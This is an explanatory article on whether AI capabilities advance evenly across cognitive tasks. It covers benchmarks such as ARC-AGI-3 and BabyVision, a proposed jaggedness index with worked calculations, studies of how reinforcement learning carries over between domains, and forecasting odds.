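# Even or Uneven: AI Progress Across Cognitive Tasks, and the Wagers and Scores Used to Forecast It

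## The question and the terms needed to follow it

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems have improved quickly in the 2020s, but faster in some kinds of mental work than in others. The same system can do a task that takes a person years of training and then fail at something most people do without thinking. Researchers say such a system has a *jagged profile*, a pattern of strengths and weaknesses that differs markedly from the human one. Forecasters disagree about whether the unevenness will last, and their views on this affect their estimates of when machines could do whole jobs.

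In late 2026, Ethan Mollick, who studies entrepreneurship at the Wharton School, tried Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5.2 before its public launch and found its performance uneven. *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, published in his newsletter One Useful Thing, describes the results. When he asked for an original research paper, the model picked the question, found public data and estimated that new company registrations in Colorado rose by about 17% when the state cut its filing fee from $50 to $1, and that British registrations fell by about 17% when the fee there rose from £12 to £50. On a first read, Mollick thought the work was better than he would expect from second-year PhD students. But the paper ran to 182 pages, because the model responded to every criticism by adding a new analysis and never cut anything. Mollick also had it build a website about a poetry course that W. H. Auden taught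 in 1941. The first version was accurate but so dull that he called it a "brutal slog", and the model did not detect the problem, though most people can tell when a page bores them. These are one user's impressions, and Mollick was unsure whether to blame the model's taste or his own instructions.

Older examples are cruder. A few months after AI systems had solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a software engineer named Anuradha Weeraman told several chatbots that he had to take his car to a repair shop 50 metres away, and asked whether he should walk or drive. They told him to walk, according to Metz (2026) in *How ‘jagged intelligence’ can reframe the AI debate*. Models also scored poorly on *BabyVision* (2026), a set of 388 visual questions on skills that children have with little or no help from language. When it came out, the best model counted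 stacked 3D blocks correctly 20.5% of the time and people 100%, according to The Decoder's *Even the best AI models fail at visual tasks toddlers handle easily*. Newer models have since replaced the ones tested, such as GPT-5.2, and Metz notes that many weaknesses that critics listed in 2024 and early 2025 have gone.

Do AI capabilities advance together or separately? In *Taking Jaggedness Seriously*, a talk to an audience inclined to expect very powerful AI soon, Toner described several ways the current unevenness could change. AI's strongest abilities could pull further ahead, all its abilities could improve evenly, or its weakest could catch up. Her clearest example of the view that the unevenness will vanish is a chart by the writer Leopold Aschenbrenner. It labels GPT-2 a preschooler, GPT-3 an elementary schooler and GPT-4 a smart high schooler, then extends a straight line to an automated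 AI researcher. Children get better at nearly everything as they move up through school, so the labels assume *even progress*, meaning similar progress across cognitive tasks. Toner suspects that important weaknesses will persist. She also thinks AI may well surpass people at most or all things in the long run, so she disagrees with the chart about the order in which skills arrive and the time between them.

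People can argue about this for years without finding out who was right, because a phrase like "human-level" can be interpreted to fit almost any outcome. To make a wager, they have to write down what would count as being right and stake something on it. A scoring rule serves a similar purpose without the money. Forecasters state probabilities, and once the outcomes are known, a formula turns each probability into a score that anyone can compare.

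### How a language model learns

Most of the systems in this debate are large language models, which are programs with a huge number of adjustable numerical settings. Such a model takes a sequence of *tokens* (words, parts of words or other symbols) and assigns a probability to every token that could come next.

Training starts with *pre-training* on text. The model receives the beginning of a passage and gives its probabilities for the next token. A training procedure then adjusts the model's settings to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. Developers repeat this over an enormous body of text. The usual measure of error is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the right token. At *p* = 0.2 the error is about 1.61, and at *p* = 0.8 it is about 0.22.

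Bhatia (2026), in *How a Simple Puzzle Reveals the Jagged Edge of AI's Abilities*, uses the 15 puzzle to illustrate how guessing the next word could produce a skill. In the puzzle, the player slides numbered tiles around a four-by-four grid until they are in order. Bhatia invents a language of 17 symbols: one for each tile, one for the empty square, and a full stop that means "solved". Each sentence opens with 16 symbols that describe the starting board, and every symbol after that records which tile moves, so a model that predicts the next symbol is predicting the next move. If it does so reliably for any scrambled board, one could argue that it has learned to solve the puzzle, although no one has programmed the rules into it.

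*Reinforcement learning* follows pre-training. The model attempts a problem many times, a checker marks the attempts, and training makes the model more likely to produce the kind of output that earned a reward. Metz explains that this suits mathematics and programming because an answer is right or wrong, and code passes or fails its test. Good and bad are much harder to define in creative writing or philosophy. A *checkable task* is one whose answer a developer can verify cheaply and automatically, which makes the task usable for this kind of training.

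The two stages affect the evenness of progress differently. Pre-training should improve many skills at once because it draws on nearly everything people write, though the internet holds comparatively little about what happens in the physical world. Reinforcement learning acts most strongly on tasks for which developers have a checker. How much those gains carry over to other work has to be measured, because it can't be determined from the training recipe alone.

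### Benchmarks, human baselines and saturation

A *benchmark* is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring method, which researchers use to compare AI models. A *human baseline* is the measured performance of a stated group of people on the same tasks. A benchmark reaches *saturation* when the best models score so close to the maximum that it no longer separates them.

ARC-AGI-3 went through most of this in half a year. The researcher François Chollet and the non-profit ARC Prize released it in March 2026. It consists of hundreds of game-like puzzles without instructions, and according to Metz an average, untrained person can solve all of them. *Every AI Model Fails This New Intelligence Test* (Harvey, 2026) reported launch scores of under 1% for the leading models and 100% for people. In results ARC Prize published by October, GPT-6 scored 99.95%, Gemini 4 Argon 97.46% and GPT-6.1 Sol 96.37%.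 The test has little left to measure among those three, but it still separates weaker models very well. Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored 72.44%, Grok 4.7 about 10%, and Claude Haiku 5.5 2.82%, despite scoring 89% on the first test in the same series.

A claim that a model has "passed humans" means little unless it names the people and the task. *KidVis* (2026) compared 20 models with children aged six and seven on ten kinds of visual task. GPQA, a benchmark Toner discusses, contains PhD-level questions that a web search is not supposed to answer. Toner notes that models which got about half of GPQA right could not reliably say whether two lines in a picture crossed once or twice. Those models were far above most adults on GPQA but behind schoolchildren at counting the crossings.

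Benchmarks also contain mistakes. Stanford HAI's *Technical Performance* cites a review that found invalid questions in widely used tests, from 2% of MMLU Math to 42% of GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. A faulty answer key can mark a correct answer wrong, so a test may stop measuring improvement at a score some way below 100%.

A saturated test also doesn't prove that a model has mastered the skill it is named for. *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026) reports that models have largely saturated several benchmarks that researchers built to stop them from answering picture questions without looking at the picture, yet the models still have perceptual weaknesses. The paper therefore introduces 17 tasks that require a viewer to look repeatedly. It is sensible for researchers to write new tests where models still fail, but as a result, a current list of hard benchmarks will show weak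 spots no matter how even the underlying progress is.

### From Moravec's paradox to the jagged frontier

The observation is much older than language models. In *Mind Children*, the roboticist Hans Moravec (1988) noted that computers could fairly easily reach adult level on intelligence tests or at checkers, but that matching a one-year-old's perception and movement remained difficult or impossible for them. This became known as *Moravec's paradox*, and he explained it by evolution. Natural selection has worked on seeing and moving for hundreds of millions of years, so people do both without noticing any effort. Abstract reasoning feels hard because it is recent and not well optimised. An engineer starting from nothing should therefore find the effortless skills harder to copy.

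*KidVis* presents its results as confirming the paradox in vision, and the gap it found between models and young children is consistent with that. The late-2026 failures fit the paradox less well. Cutting a paper to a sensible length is a recent human skill, though sensing what will bore another person may be an ancient one. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan makes the more basic objection that the paradox describes which problems AI researchers find worth working on, and does not predict which will turn out easy or hard for AI. If he is right, the famous contrasts are partly a product of selection, as is the list of unsaturated benchmarks. People are less likely to cite tasks that are easy for both humans and machines, or hopeless for both.

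The current vocabulary comes from an experiment with 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group. *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, by Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues, first reported it in a September 2023 working paper. The researchers measured each consultant's starting performance, then randomly assigned them to work without AI, with the model GPT-4, or with GPT-4 and a short overview of prompt writing. Some of the work involved ideas, analysis and persuasive writing for a new product. The other assignment was a brand strategy case that required combining spreadsheet figures with hints in interview notes.

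According to Harvard Business School's *Back to the Beginnings of AI at Work* (2026), which summarises the published version, consultants with GPT-4 completed 12.2% more subtasks on the product work, worked roughly 25% faster and produced work that graders rated about 32% higher. In 2023 the lead author had given an average gain of 40%, in VentureBeat's *Enterprise workers gain 40 percent performance boost from GPT-4, Harvard study finds*. But on the strategy case, consultants without AI were right 84.5% of the time, those with GPT-4 70.6%, and those who had also seen the prompting overview 60%. GPT-4 handled the numbers correctly but missed the key point in the interviews, and many consultants followed its answer.

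The *jagged technological frontier* is the boundary between what AI can and cannot do, and it is jagged because tasks that seem about equally hard to people fall on both sides of it. The trial's two assignments are enough to show that the boundary exists, but not where most tasks fall. The trial also measured people working with GPT-4, never the model alone, and GPT-4 is several generations old, so the 60% is not a measure of current systems. A more lasting finding is that experienced professionals could not tell when to distrust the model on work close to their daily tasks.

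Andrej Karpathy, a founding researcher at OpenAI, coined the related phrase "jagged intelligence" in 2024. In remarks that Metz quotes, he contrasts AI with the human brain, in which many abilities are "highly correlated" and improve together from birth to adulthood. This contrast turns a list of funny failures into a statistical claim that forecasters can use.

### Odds, and the last skill to arrive

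A forecaster who gives a claim a probability of 90% expects about nine out of ten such claims to come true. Bettors often express probabilities as odds. At 10:1 *on*, a bettor risks 10 to win 1. Ten wins make up for one loss, so the bettor breaks even by winning ten bets in eleven. Odds of 10:1 on therefore mean a probability of 10/11, or about 91%, and odds of 10:1 *against* mean 1/11, or about 9%.

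Suppose a job consists of ten skills, and a forecaster gives each a 90% chance of being within reach of AI by 2035. If the skills arrive independently, the chance that AI can do the whole job by then is 0.9^10, or about 35%. If either all of them arrive or none does, the chance is 90%, even though the forecaster's estimate for each skill is the same. The job can be fully automated only once AI has the last skill, and how late that happens depends on how closely the skills' arrival dates are linked. This link also affects how to judge a track record, since ten correct forecasts about skills that arrive together amount to roughly one correct forecast.

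Real jobs can change a great deal before AI has every skill they require. Alex Imas, an economist whom Metz interviewed, expects AI to automate some of a job's tasks and leave others, which may give the worker time for bigger things. Mollick had a similar experience when he asked Fable 5.2 for a business that would need no more than 20 minutes of his time a month. He got a plausible plan but doubted that the model could run the company alone, and thought a few hours of human work a week might fill the gap. The work left to people still limits the speedup. If AI does nine tenths of a research project instantly but a person must do the remaining tenth at the old speed, the project goes only ten times faster.

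Some forecasters expect AI to close its last gaps quickly, because they think that once AI can automate AI research, it can work on whatever it is still bad at. Toner treats this as a standard reason to expect jaggedness to disappear and accepts that they may be right. But AI research consists of many tasks, from writing code to deciding which result is worth a year of work, and this rapid progress cannot fully begin until AI can do the last of them.

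## Four meanings of even progress, and how unevenness is measured

"Even progress" has at least four meanings, and evidence for one often doesn't support the others. Andrej Karpathy is talking about which abilities go together when he contrasts AI with a brain whose abilities are highly correlated. Toner's doubts about the chart that runs from preschooler to automated researcher are mostly about timing. People discuss both claims as jaggedness, but either could be true without the other.

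### Level, speed, correlation and date

*Equal level* means that AI ranks the same relative to people on every task, for example above 70% of adults at both algebra and map reading. *Equal speed* means that it improves by the same amount each year on every task. *Correlation* means that a model that scores higher than other models on one task tends to score higher on the others too. Statisticians measure it between two tasks with a coefficient, *r*, which is 1 when the models' scores on both tasks rise together along a straight line, 0 when the scores have no linear relation, and −1 when one falls along a straight line as the other rises. A *shared date* means that AI passes some chosen human level on all the tasks at about the same time.

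The invented figures below track the best available model's scores in two skills. Zero is the average adult's score, and one unit is one human *standard deviation*, a measure of how widely people's scores spread around their average.

| Skill | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra | 0.5 | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| Map reading | −2.5 | −1.5 | −0.5 |

Both skills gain one unit a year, so they improve at the same speed. They are also perfectly correlated, because each year's model beats its predecessor at both. But map reading stays three units behind algebra. If the trend held before Year 1 and continues after Year 3, AI passes the average adult in the two skills three years apart.

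If algebra had instead scored −1, −0.5 and 0 over the three years, and map reading −4, −2 and 0, both skills would have reached the average adult's level in Year 3, but map reading would have improved four times as fast. AI as a whole can also look even when the two skills are not positively correlated across models. If one company's model scores 2 at algebra and 0 at map reading, and a rival's model scores 0 at algebra and 2 at map reading, the best score on the market is 2 in both skills, but neither model can do a job that needs a 2 in both.

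*LLM Jaggedness Unlocks Scientific Creativity* (Mathur, Boscoboinik and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern in real data. The study gave 30 versions of 19 models 155 open-ended scientific questions, such as a request for an experiment that could detect a new force of nature. Each model kept adding ideas until one was incoherent or too similar to an earlier one, and its score was the number of valid ideas. Models that did well on an older test of general creativity mostly did well on this one. The correlation was *r* = 0.76, which squares to 0.58, so general creativity leaves about 40% of the variation in scientific creativity unexplained. The two tests ranked the models differently, and individual models were uneven within science. Gemini 2.5 Pro was strong on condensed matter physics and weaker on nanoscience, while a version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet did best on neuroscience and less well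 on fundamental physics. The study compares models with one another rather than with people, so it provides evidence on correlation but not on level.

### The jaggedness index

Of the four claims, equal level is the one for which researchers have proposed a formula. Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, start with the model's score on each task, subtract the human mean and divide by the human standard deviation. The result is a *z-score*, the number of human standard deviations by which the model is above or below the average person. Then they clip it: anything above a limit *C* counts as *C*, and anything below −*C* counts as −*C*. For task *i*, with model score *x*, human mean μ and human standard deviation σ,

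*z*ᵢ = max(−*C*, min(*C*, (*x*ᵢ − μᵢ) / σᵢ))

The *jaggedness index*, *J*, is the standard deviation of the model's clipped z-scores across all *N* tasks, where *z̄* is their mean:

*J* = √[ (1/*N*) Σ (*z*ᵢ − *z̄*)² ]

A model gets zero if it is the same distance above the human average on every task, or the same distance below it on every task. The highest possible value is *C*, for a model at the upper limit on half its tasks and the lower limit on the rest.

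The authors, who work at Google DeepMind, try the formula on two Google models with *C* = 3. One test is AIME 2025, a mathematics contest scored out of 15, on which they put the human mean at 6.24 and the standard deviation at 3.5. The other is ARC-AGI-1, the first puzzle test in the series that led to ARC-AGI-3, with a human mean of 64.2% and a standard deviation of 22.8 points.

| Model | AIME 2025 | z-score | ARC-AGI-1 | z-score | *J* |
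|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 13.20 | 1.99 | 41% | −1.02 | 1.50 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 14.25 | 2.29 | 75% | 0.47 | 0.91 |

With only two tasks, *J* is half the gap between the z-scores. Morris and colleagues interpret the fall of about 0.60 as Gemini becoming smoother, because visual reasoning improved more than mathematics did. They use the example to illustrate the method and don't endorse the two benchmarks.

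### Ceilings, floors and ordinary people

About four fifths of that fall was unavoidable, because AIME could not register a large enough gain in mathematics to match the gain in visual reasoning. This calculation is not in the paper but uses its figures. A perfect score gives a z-score of only 2.50 on AIME and 1.57 on ARC-AGI-1, so Gemini 2.5 Pro's successor could gain at most 0.51 in mathematics but up to 2.59 in visual reasoning. Once Gemini 3 Pro had reached 75% on ARC-AGI-1, the index could have stayed at 1.50 only with a mathematics z-score of about 3.5, which is above both the 2.50 for a perfect score and the limit of 3. Even a perfect AIME score would have left the index at 1.01.

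Any model that gets full marks on both tests has an index of about 0.47, so the index would stay the same even if later models improved greatly in mathematics and not at all in visual reasoning. A model that scores zero on both has a similar index, 0.52. A low index can therefore come from well-rounded ability, or from tests that are far too easy or far too hard for the model.

Tasks that nearly everyone can do cause a different problem. Suppose people average 99% on some task, with a standard deviation of one point. A model that scores 20% and a model that scores 90% are both more than three standard deviations below the mean, so both get −3, and the index does not reflect the 70-point difference between them. When everyone gets 100%, as people did at counting stacked blocks in *BabyVision*, the standard deviation is zero and the score is undefined. These problems matter because failures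 at easy tasks are what first made people talk about jaggedness.

Morris and colleagues accept that the limit *C* is somewhat arbitrary. They suggest tying it to the 99th or 99.9th percentile of human performance, which would put it at about 2.3 or 3.1, or replacing the standard deviation with a measure based on medians, which extreme scores barely affect. Either change would make the index less sensitive to outliers, but neither would recover differences that the test missed because it was too easy or too hard.

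It is also unclear how high an index has to be before it counts as inhuman. Morris and colleagues point out that nobody is equally good at everything, so they compare models with the average of a group. But a person compared with that average would not get zero either. Suppose people's scores on two tests follow a bell curve and correlate at 0.5. The gap between one person's two z-scores then has a standard deviation of 1. On these assumptions, about 7% of people would have an index above Gemini 3 Pro's 0.91, and about 0.3% would be above the older Gemini 2.5 Pro's 1.50. The 0.5 is a guess, and finding out how unusual 0.91 is would require giving the same people both tests.

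### Whose average, and on which tasks

The worked example also compares the models with two different groups of people. Morris and colleagues describe the average on AIME, an invitation-only contest for strong school students, as an expert average, but they describe the ARC-AGI-1 average simply as human. If the AIME baseline were instead ordinary adults, averaging 1 point with a standard deviation of 1.5 (invented figures), both Gemini models would reach the limit of 3 in mathematics. Their indices would rise from 1.50 and 0.91 to 2.01 and 1.26, so the same models would look considerably more jagged.

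The right comparison group depends on the purpose. Average adults are a sensible choice for judging how alien a model's abilities are. Morris and colleagues think experts may be more useful for practical skills with economic or safety consequences. For cybersecurity, for example, they suggest comparing a model with expert programmers. Changing only the group can shift a forecast of when AI will reach "human level" by years.

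The list of tasks matters at least as much. Morris and colleagues describe three ways to draw one up:

- Cognitive abilities, such as memory and reasoning. Psychologists have studied these for a long time, and ten to twenty categories cover them, but researchers have yet to show that a good score on such a test means an AI model will do well at real work. A list built around human minds may also leave out abilities that only machines have.
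- Practical skills, such as writing or coding. Users understand these more easily, but one European catalogue contains about 14,000 of them, and any short selection is hard to justify.
- Deployed uses, meaning the work people actually give to AI. This is closest to economic impact, but it lags behind what models can do and changes as the economy changes.

*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) is by a group of DeepMind researchers, three of whom also worked on the jaggedness paper. It divides cognition into ten faculties in order to track progress toward artificial general intelligence (AGI), a loose term for AI with the full breadth of human ability. Eight faculties are basic: perception, generation (producing speech, text or movement), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowing and controlling one's own thinking) and executive functions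 (such as planning and resisting impulses). The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of these. Burnell and colleagues expect that a system with a serious weakness in any one faculty will be unable to do some things that most people can do.

To measure the faculties, Burnell and colleagues would give a system a broad set of private tasks that it could not have seen in training, and have an independent party check the tasks and results. A representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education would do the same tasks under the same conditions. For each faculty, the researchers would then report the percentage of people the system beats. This avoids dividing by a tiny standard deviation, but a system that beats everyone in the sample can't score any higher. The taxonomy has not yet produced a measurement of unevenness. The profiles in the paper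 are of imaginary systems, and the researchers see large gaps in existing tests of metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition.

Other groups divide cognitive abilities differently. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) uses 18 scales, five of them for branches of knowledge, and omits vision because it tests only text. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, has nine indicators. It combines knowledge, learning and memory in one, but has separate indicators for vision, manipulation and robotic intelligence. A language model that knows a great deal but can't handle objects will look better on a list with five entries for knowledge than on one with three for seeing and handling things.

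These divisions also change the index. Suppose a model scores two standard deviations above people on every knowledge task and one below on every physical task. *J* is 1.50 if the list has one task of each kind, but 1.12 if five of its six tasks test knowledge. An index is therefore close to meaningless without its task list, and two indices are comparable only if they use the same list.

Even a fixed list depends on benchmarks that may not test what their names suggest. Zhou and colleagues found that many common benchmarks require abilities their designers never mentioned, or lack questions across the full range of difficulty for the ability they are meant to measure. Test designers can also make an item harder by combining several easy ones. If a model gets a simple sum right 95% of the time and an item requires ten correct sums in a row, the model passes only about 60% of the time, so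 it looks weak at arithmetic even though each sum is easy.

### Capability has no natural unit

A deeper objection to measuring unevenness at all is that comparing gains in two skills requires a unit that means the same thing in both and at every point on the scale. A metre is such a unit for length, but no one has one for capability. *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem*, a post on the forum LessWrong, makes this argument using FrontierMath, a set of 300 difficult mathematics problems. A gain of 20 percentage points means the model solved 60 more problems. The score would be the same whether the model had become much better at mathematics in general or had learned one trick that solved 60 similar problems. The writer claims no real background in benchmarking, but the argument doesn't depend on expertise. Scores can often rank models, but they are much less reliable for measuring how far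 apart the models are.

The post is less critical of measures with natural units, such as an AI agent's profits or METR's time horizons, which measure tasks by how long they take a skilled person. But these are units of money and time, and a model that can do tasks twice as long is not necessarily twice as capable. Many skills also have no obvious price or duration.

Zhou and colleagues try to build the missing unit by rating the demands of each question instead of starting from the percentage a model gets right. On each of their 18 scales, a question is at level *l* if roughly one person in 10^(*l*−1) could answer it, so about one person in ten could answer a level 2 question and one in a thousand a level 4 question. They wrote rubrics for the levels and had the model GPT-4o apply them to 16,108 questions. Its ratings agreed well with a consensus of human raters. A model's ability on a scale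 is then roughly the level at which it gets half the questions right, provided the questions are no harder in any other respect. *Tracking AI progress across 18 cognitive dimensions* notes that adding new models does not change the scores of old ones, whereas it can in the Epoch Capabilities Index, a single score that the research group Epoch AI fits to many benchmarks at once.

The work appeared in *Nature* in April 2026. According to Cambridge Judge Business School's *New study's model predicts how AI will perform on unseen tasks*, it explains that studies disagree about whether AI can reason because their tests demanded very different amounts of reasoning. This is an advantage over a bare percentage. The scales also have no maximum in principle, but the rubrics group everything from level 5 upward together, so abilities beyond that are extrapolations. The link between levels and people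 is a rule of thumb based partly on education statistics. The claim that only one person in 10,000 could answer a level 5 question was not checked by testing that many people.

Even if every level were accurate, the scale would not settle which skill is improving faster. Suppose a model rises from level 2 to level 3 in one skill and from level 4 to level 5 in another. On this scale the two gains are equal, because in each case a tenth as many people can solve the questions at the higher level. But on a bell curve, the best tenth of people begins 1.28 standard deviations above the mean, and the best hundredth, thousandth and ten-thousandth begin at 2.33, 3.09 and 3.72. Measured in z-scores, the first skill gained 1.05 and the second only 0.63. Both scales are based on how people perform, and no experiment could show which has the correct spacing.

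Coarse scales can hide unevenness. In 2025 the OECD rated AI systems between level 2 and level 3 on all nine of its five-level indicators, with human equivalence towards the top. Those ratings made AI look fairly even, although language models were doing competition mathematics while robots could not reliably tidy a kitchen. A measure can also exaggerate unevenness. Mathur and colleagues report that the number of ideas varied much more from question to question in stronger models than in weaker ones. But a count can't go below zero, so a model that averages three ideas has far less room to vary than one that averages thirty. Some of the extra spread would therefore appear even if the models were equally consistent in proportion to their averages.

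This affects some of the four claims more than others. Stretching one part of a scale can make equal speed appear or disappear, and it also changes the jaggedness index, which is built from distances. Comparisons of levels by percentile don't change, because a model that beats 70% of people still beats 70% of them after the stretching. Correlations between two rankings don't change either. Crossing dates also stay the same, because the human mark moves along with the model's score. For example, Gemini 2.5 Pro was below the human average on ARC-AGI-1 and Gemini 3 Pro was above it, whatever the units.

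## The argument that capabilities rise together

The case for even progress rests on three claims. First, a single model, trained in a single process, now handles most cognitive tasks. Second, training it on some tasks also makes it better at others. Third, human abilities stay within a narrow range while AI improves quickly, so even a very uneven AI should soon surpass people at everything. The first two claims suggest that skills will improve together, while the third would hold even if they didn't.

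### One model for most tasks

The chess programs that beat world champions could only play chess, but companies now sell single models that write code, answer medical questions and edit essays. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president and co-founder, said in 2026 that speech, image generation and text are "all kind of one model" with small adjustments, according to R&D World.

When a company replaces such a model, every skill changes on the same day, but not necessarily by the same amount. Ilya Sutskever, another OpenAI co-founder, who now runs SSI, said in Patel's late 2025 interview *Ilya Sutskever* that more pre-training makes a model better at everything "more or less uniformly". He also said that the supply of text is finite and that, judging by what people post online, companies now spend more computing power on reinforcement learning than on pre-training. Reinforcement learning requires developers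 to choose which tasks to train on. If he is right, pre-training, the stage that improves everything, is becoming a smaller part of training.

Companies also drop products that don't fit the main model. OpenAI pulled back from its video generator, Sora, because it was expensive and used different technology. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-time critic of language models, objects that the human mind has parts that work in different ways. His favourite AI system is AlphaFold 3, which only predicts molecular structures. The design of the human mind doesn't determine what one network can learn, but AlphaFold shows that the best AI for an intellectual task is sometimes a specialised one.

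### Does training carry over?

Researchers can test directly whether capabilities rise together by training a model on mathematics alone and measuring it on other tasks before and after. The most encouraging result comes from Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* They used reinforcement learning on Qwen3-14B-Base, an open model that had only been pre-trained. Its score rose from 60.4% to 87.8% on MATH500, a set of mathematics problems, from 42.6% to 57.7% on GPQA's science questions, and from 29.7% to 40.6% on LiveCodeBench, a programming test. Its score on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows instructions, barely changed, going from 69.2% to 70.0%. The training method mattered a great deal, because when the researchers instead trained the same model to imitate a stronger model's worked solutions, its IFEval score fell to about 42%.

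In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained the same Qwen model and Google's Gemma-3-12B-IT on 48,000 problems from Huan and colleagues' collection. The table gives some of the models' percentage scores before and after reinforcement learning.

| Test | Qwen before | Qwen after | Gemma before | Gemma after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 (mathematics) | 75.5 | 87.4 | 80.9 | 82.9 |
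| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 29.4 | 35.3 | 30.5 | 30.8 |
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 42.4 | 47.3 | 38.1 | 35.9 |
| ACPBench (planning) | 54.3 | 66.1 | 69.3 | 65.0 |
| ToolUse (using software tools) | 30.9 | 22.7 | 43.3 | 52.6 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 66.2 | 59.6 | 69.3 | 68.1 |

Qwen got better at science and planning and worse at using tools, and Gemma did the opposite. Gemma gained only two points on MATH500, so it had little improvement to carry over to other tasks. Qwen also got worse at following instructions, which had not happened in the earlier experiment.

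The two groups reported different starting scores for Qwen on ACPBench. Before training, Huan and colleagues measured 10.7% and Cheng, Huang and colleagues measured 54.3%, but the model finished at about 65% in both experiments. Most of the 55-point gain in Huan and colleagues' earlier study therefore probably came from how the researchers ran the test, or from the model learning to answer in the expected format, so the gain is weak evidence that training on mathematics made Qwen a better planner.

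Gains spread more easily between similar tasks. *Breaking Barriers* (Hu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) compared 18 open models with their versions from before reinforcement learning, on 16 benchmarks. On average the models gained 2.9 points on the kinds of task they had trained on and lost 3.2 on the others, though results on the others ranged from a loss of 28 points to a gain of 24. Models trained on mathematics, code or both gained 11.1 points in mathematics and 5.8 in code, but lost 0.3 on a group of tests that included law, finance and medicine. Because these models differed in many other ways, the researchers also ran a controlled experiment in which they trained three copies of one small model, each on 40,000 problems from a single domain. None improved significantly outside its own domain. But a different small model that they trained on mathematics gained 1.4 points on other subjects.

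Pre-training data may explain part of this. Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*, trained models on 3,000 examples from one of six domains at a time. The models improved readily at mathematics, code and science even when trained on other domains. To improve at logic puzzles, questions about tables and predicting a program's output, they needed training in that specific domain. The researchers note that models see far more mathematics, code and science during pre-training. *When Domains Interact* (2026) also found that training in other domains hardly improved logic and puzzle skills. If pre-training is the reason, reinforcement learning in one domain mostly brings out skills the model has already partly learned, and helps its weakest skills least.

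The studies still conflict on important details. Hu and colleagues found that mathematics training helped with code, but *Can One Domain Help Others?* (2025) found that it often made models worse at code. Mathematics was among the easiest domains to improve by training on other domains in the six-domain experiment, but it was the hardest in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026).

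Cheng, Huang and colleagues offer an explanation for such mixed results. They treat an answer as two steps: the model picks a strategy, then carries it out. In their simplified mathematical model, reinforcement learning leaves only the strategies that the training problems most favoured, in the same proportions as before. Let *S* be those strategies, *M* the ones that work on a new task, and *P*₀ the model's probabilities before training. Its chance of picking a strategy that works is then

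*P*(working strategy) = *P*₀(*S* and *M*) / *P*₀(*S*)

Suppose a model uses algebra 40% of the time, checks every case 40% of the time, and estimates 20% of the time. Training then leads it to stop estimating and use the other two methods equally often. On a new task that only algebra can solve, its chance of choosing the right method rises from 40% to 50%, but on a task that only estimation can solve, the chance falls from 20% to zero.

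Real training had a less extreme effect in the same direction. Across 240 questions, the average number of different strategies Qwen used per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66. About one answer in eight used a strategy that had not appeared in the original model's 16 attempts at that question, though 16 attempts are too few to show that the strategy was new to the model. *Not All Reasoning Generalizes* (2026) reports a similar split. A preference for working out a problem's structure carried over to new tasks, but models still needed training in a given field to do the steps reliably there.

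Sutskever told Patel that current models "generalize dramatically worse than people". His example is a coding assistant that introduces a second bug while fixing the first, then brings back the first while fixing the second. He also compares two students, one who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and becomes one of the best, and another who practises for 100 hours and also does very well. He expects the second to have the better career and thinks today's models are like the first, only more so. He also suspects that companies unintentionally choose training tasks that resemble the tests they want to look good on.

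The experiments don't contradict Sutskever, because they compare a model with its earlier self and he compares models with people. A 15-point gain in science could still be much less than a person would get from a similar amount of study. Confirming his comparison would require testing human learners too. Most of the evidence also comes from open models much smaller than the leading commercial ones, often trained on one domain at a time. Sutskever says the companies have teams that keep adding new training tasks. This could partly make up for poor carry-over by leaving fewer skills untrained. He also thinks the underlying weakness can be fixed, and regards people as proof of that.

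### Growth that outruns the gaps

AI could overtake people at everything without its skills improving together. *The Shape of AI* (Mollick, 2025) describes a picture of this that the writer Tomas Pueyo posted on X. In it, human ability hardly moves, while AI's jagged frontier grows until it passes people even where AI is weakest. AI might still be worse at running a vending machine than at mathematics, but it would be better than any person at both.

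The time this takes depends on the size of the gaps and the speed of growth. Suppose every skill improves by *v* human standard deviations a year, and the weakest is *D* standard deviations behind the strongest. AI then passes the average person at its weakest skill *D*/*v* years after it does so at its strongest. In the invented example of algebra and map reading, the wait was three years. If both skills had improved three times as fast, the wait would have been one year with the same gap.

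The width of the human range matters when forecasters disagree about whether "human level" means an average adult or a leading expert. If AI covers the distance between them in a few months, the choice of definition hardly affects the forecast date. It is hard to establish whether the range is narrow across different skills, because capability has no natural unit.

A more serious problem is that some skills may hardly be improving. In late 2025 Mollick's main example was memory. Language models do not permanently learn from new tasks as people do, and he cites a group of scientists who found rapid progress in reading, mathematics and reasoning but very little in memory. If a skill like that doesn't improve, faster progress elsewhere won't bring it to human level. Mollick also points to drawings by Colin Fraser in which AI is superhuman in some areas and never reaches others.

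Coey (2026) argues in *On Jaggedness* that if AI's weakest skills catch up with people's, its average performance will by then be far above theirs. People who judge AI by its silliest mistakes may think they are being cautious, but they will be among the last to notice how capable it has become.

Brockman's forecast is more limited than Pueyo's picture. Asked in 2026 how close AGI was, he said he was "basically 70 to 80% there". He expected AGI within a couple of years, still jagged, but with a floor high enough for it to do almost any intellectual task that people do on a computer. That excludes physical work and allows some exceptions. His evidence, as R&D World reports it, was mostly experience inside OpenAI. One engineer had been unable to get AI to do difficult systems programming, then gave a newer model a design document and watched it build, test and improve the program. Programming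 was already one of AI's best skills, so this example is weak evidence about the floor. Brockman also has a commercial interest in the forecast.

### When one weak link holds up the work

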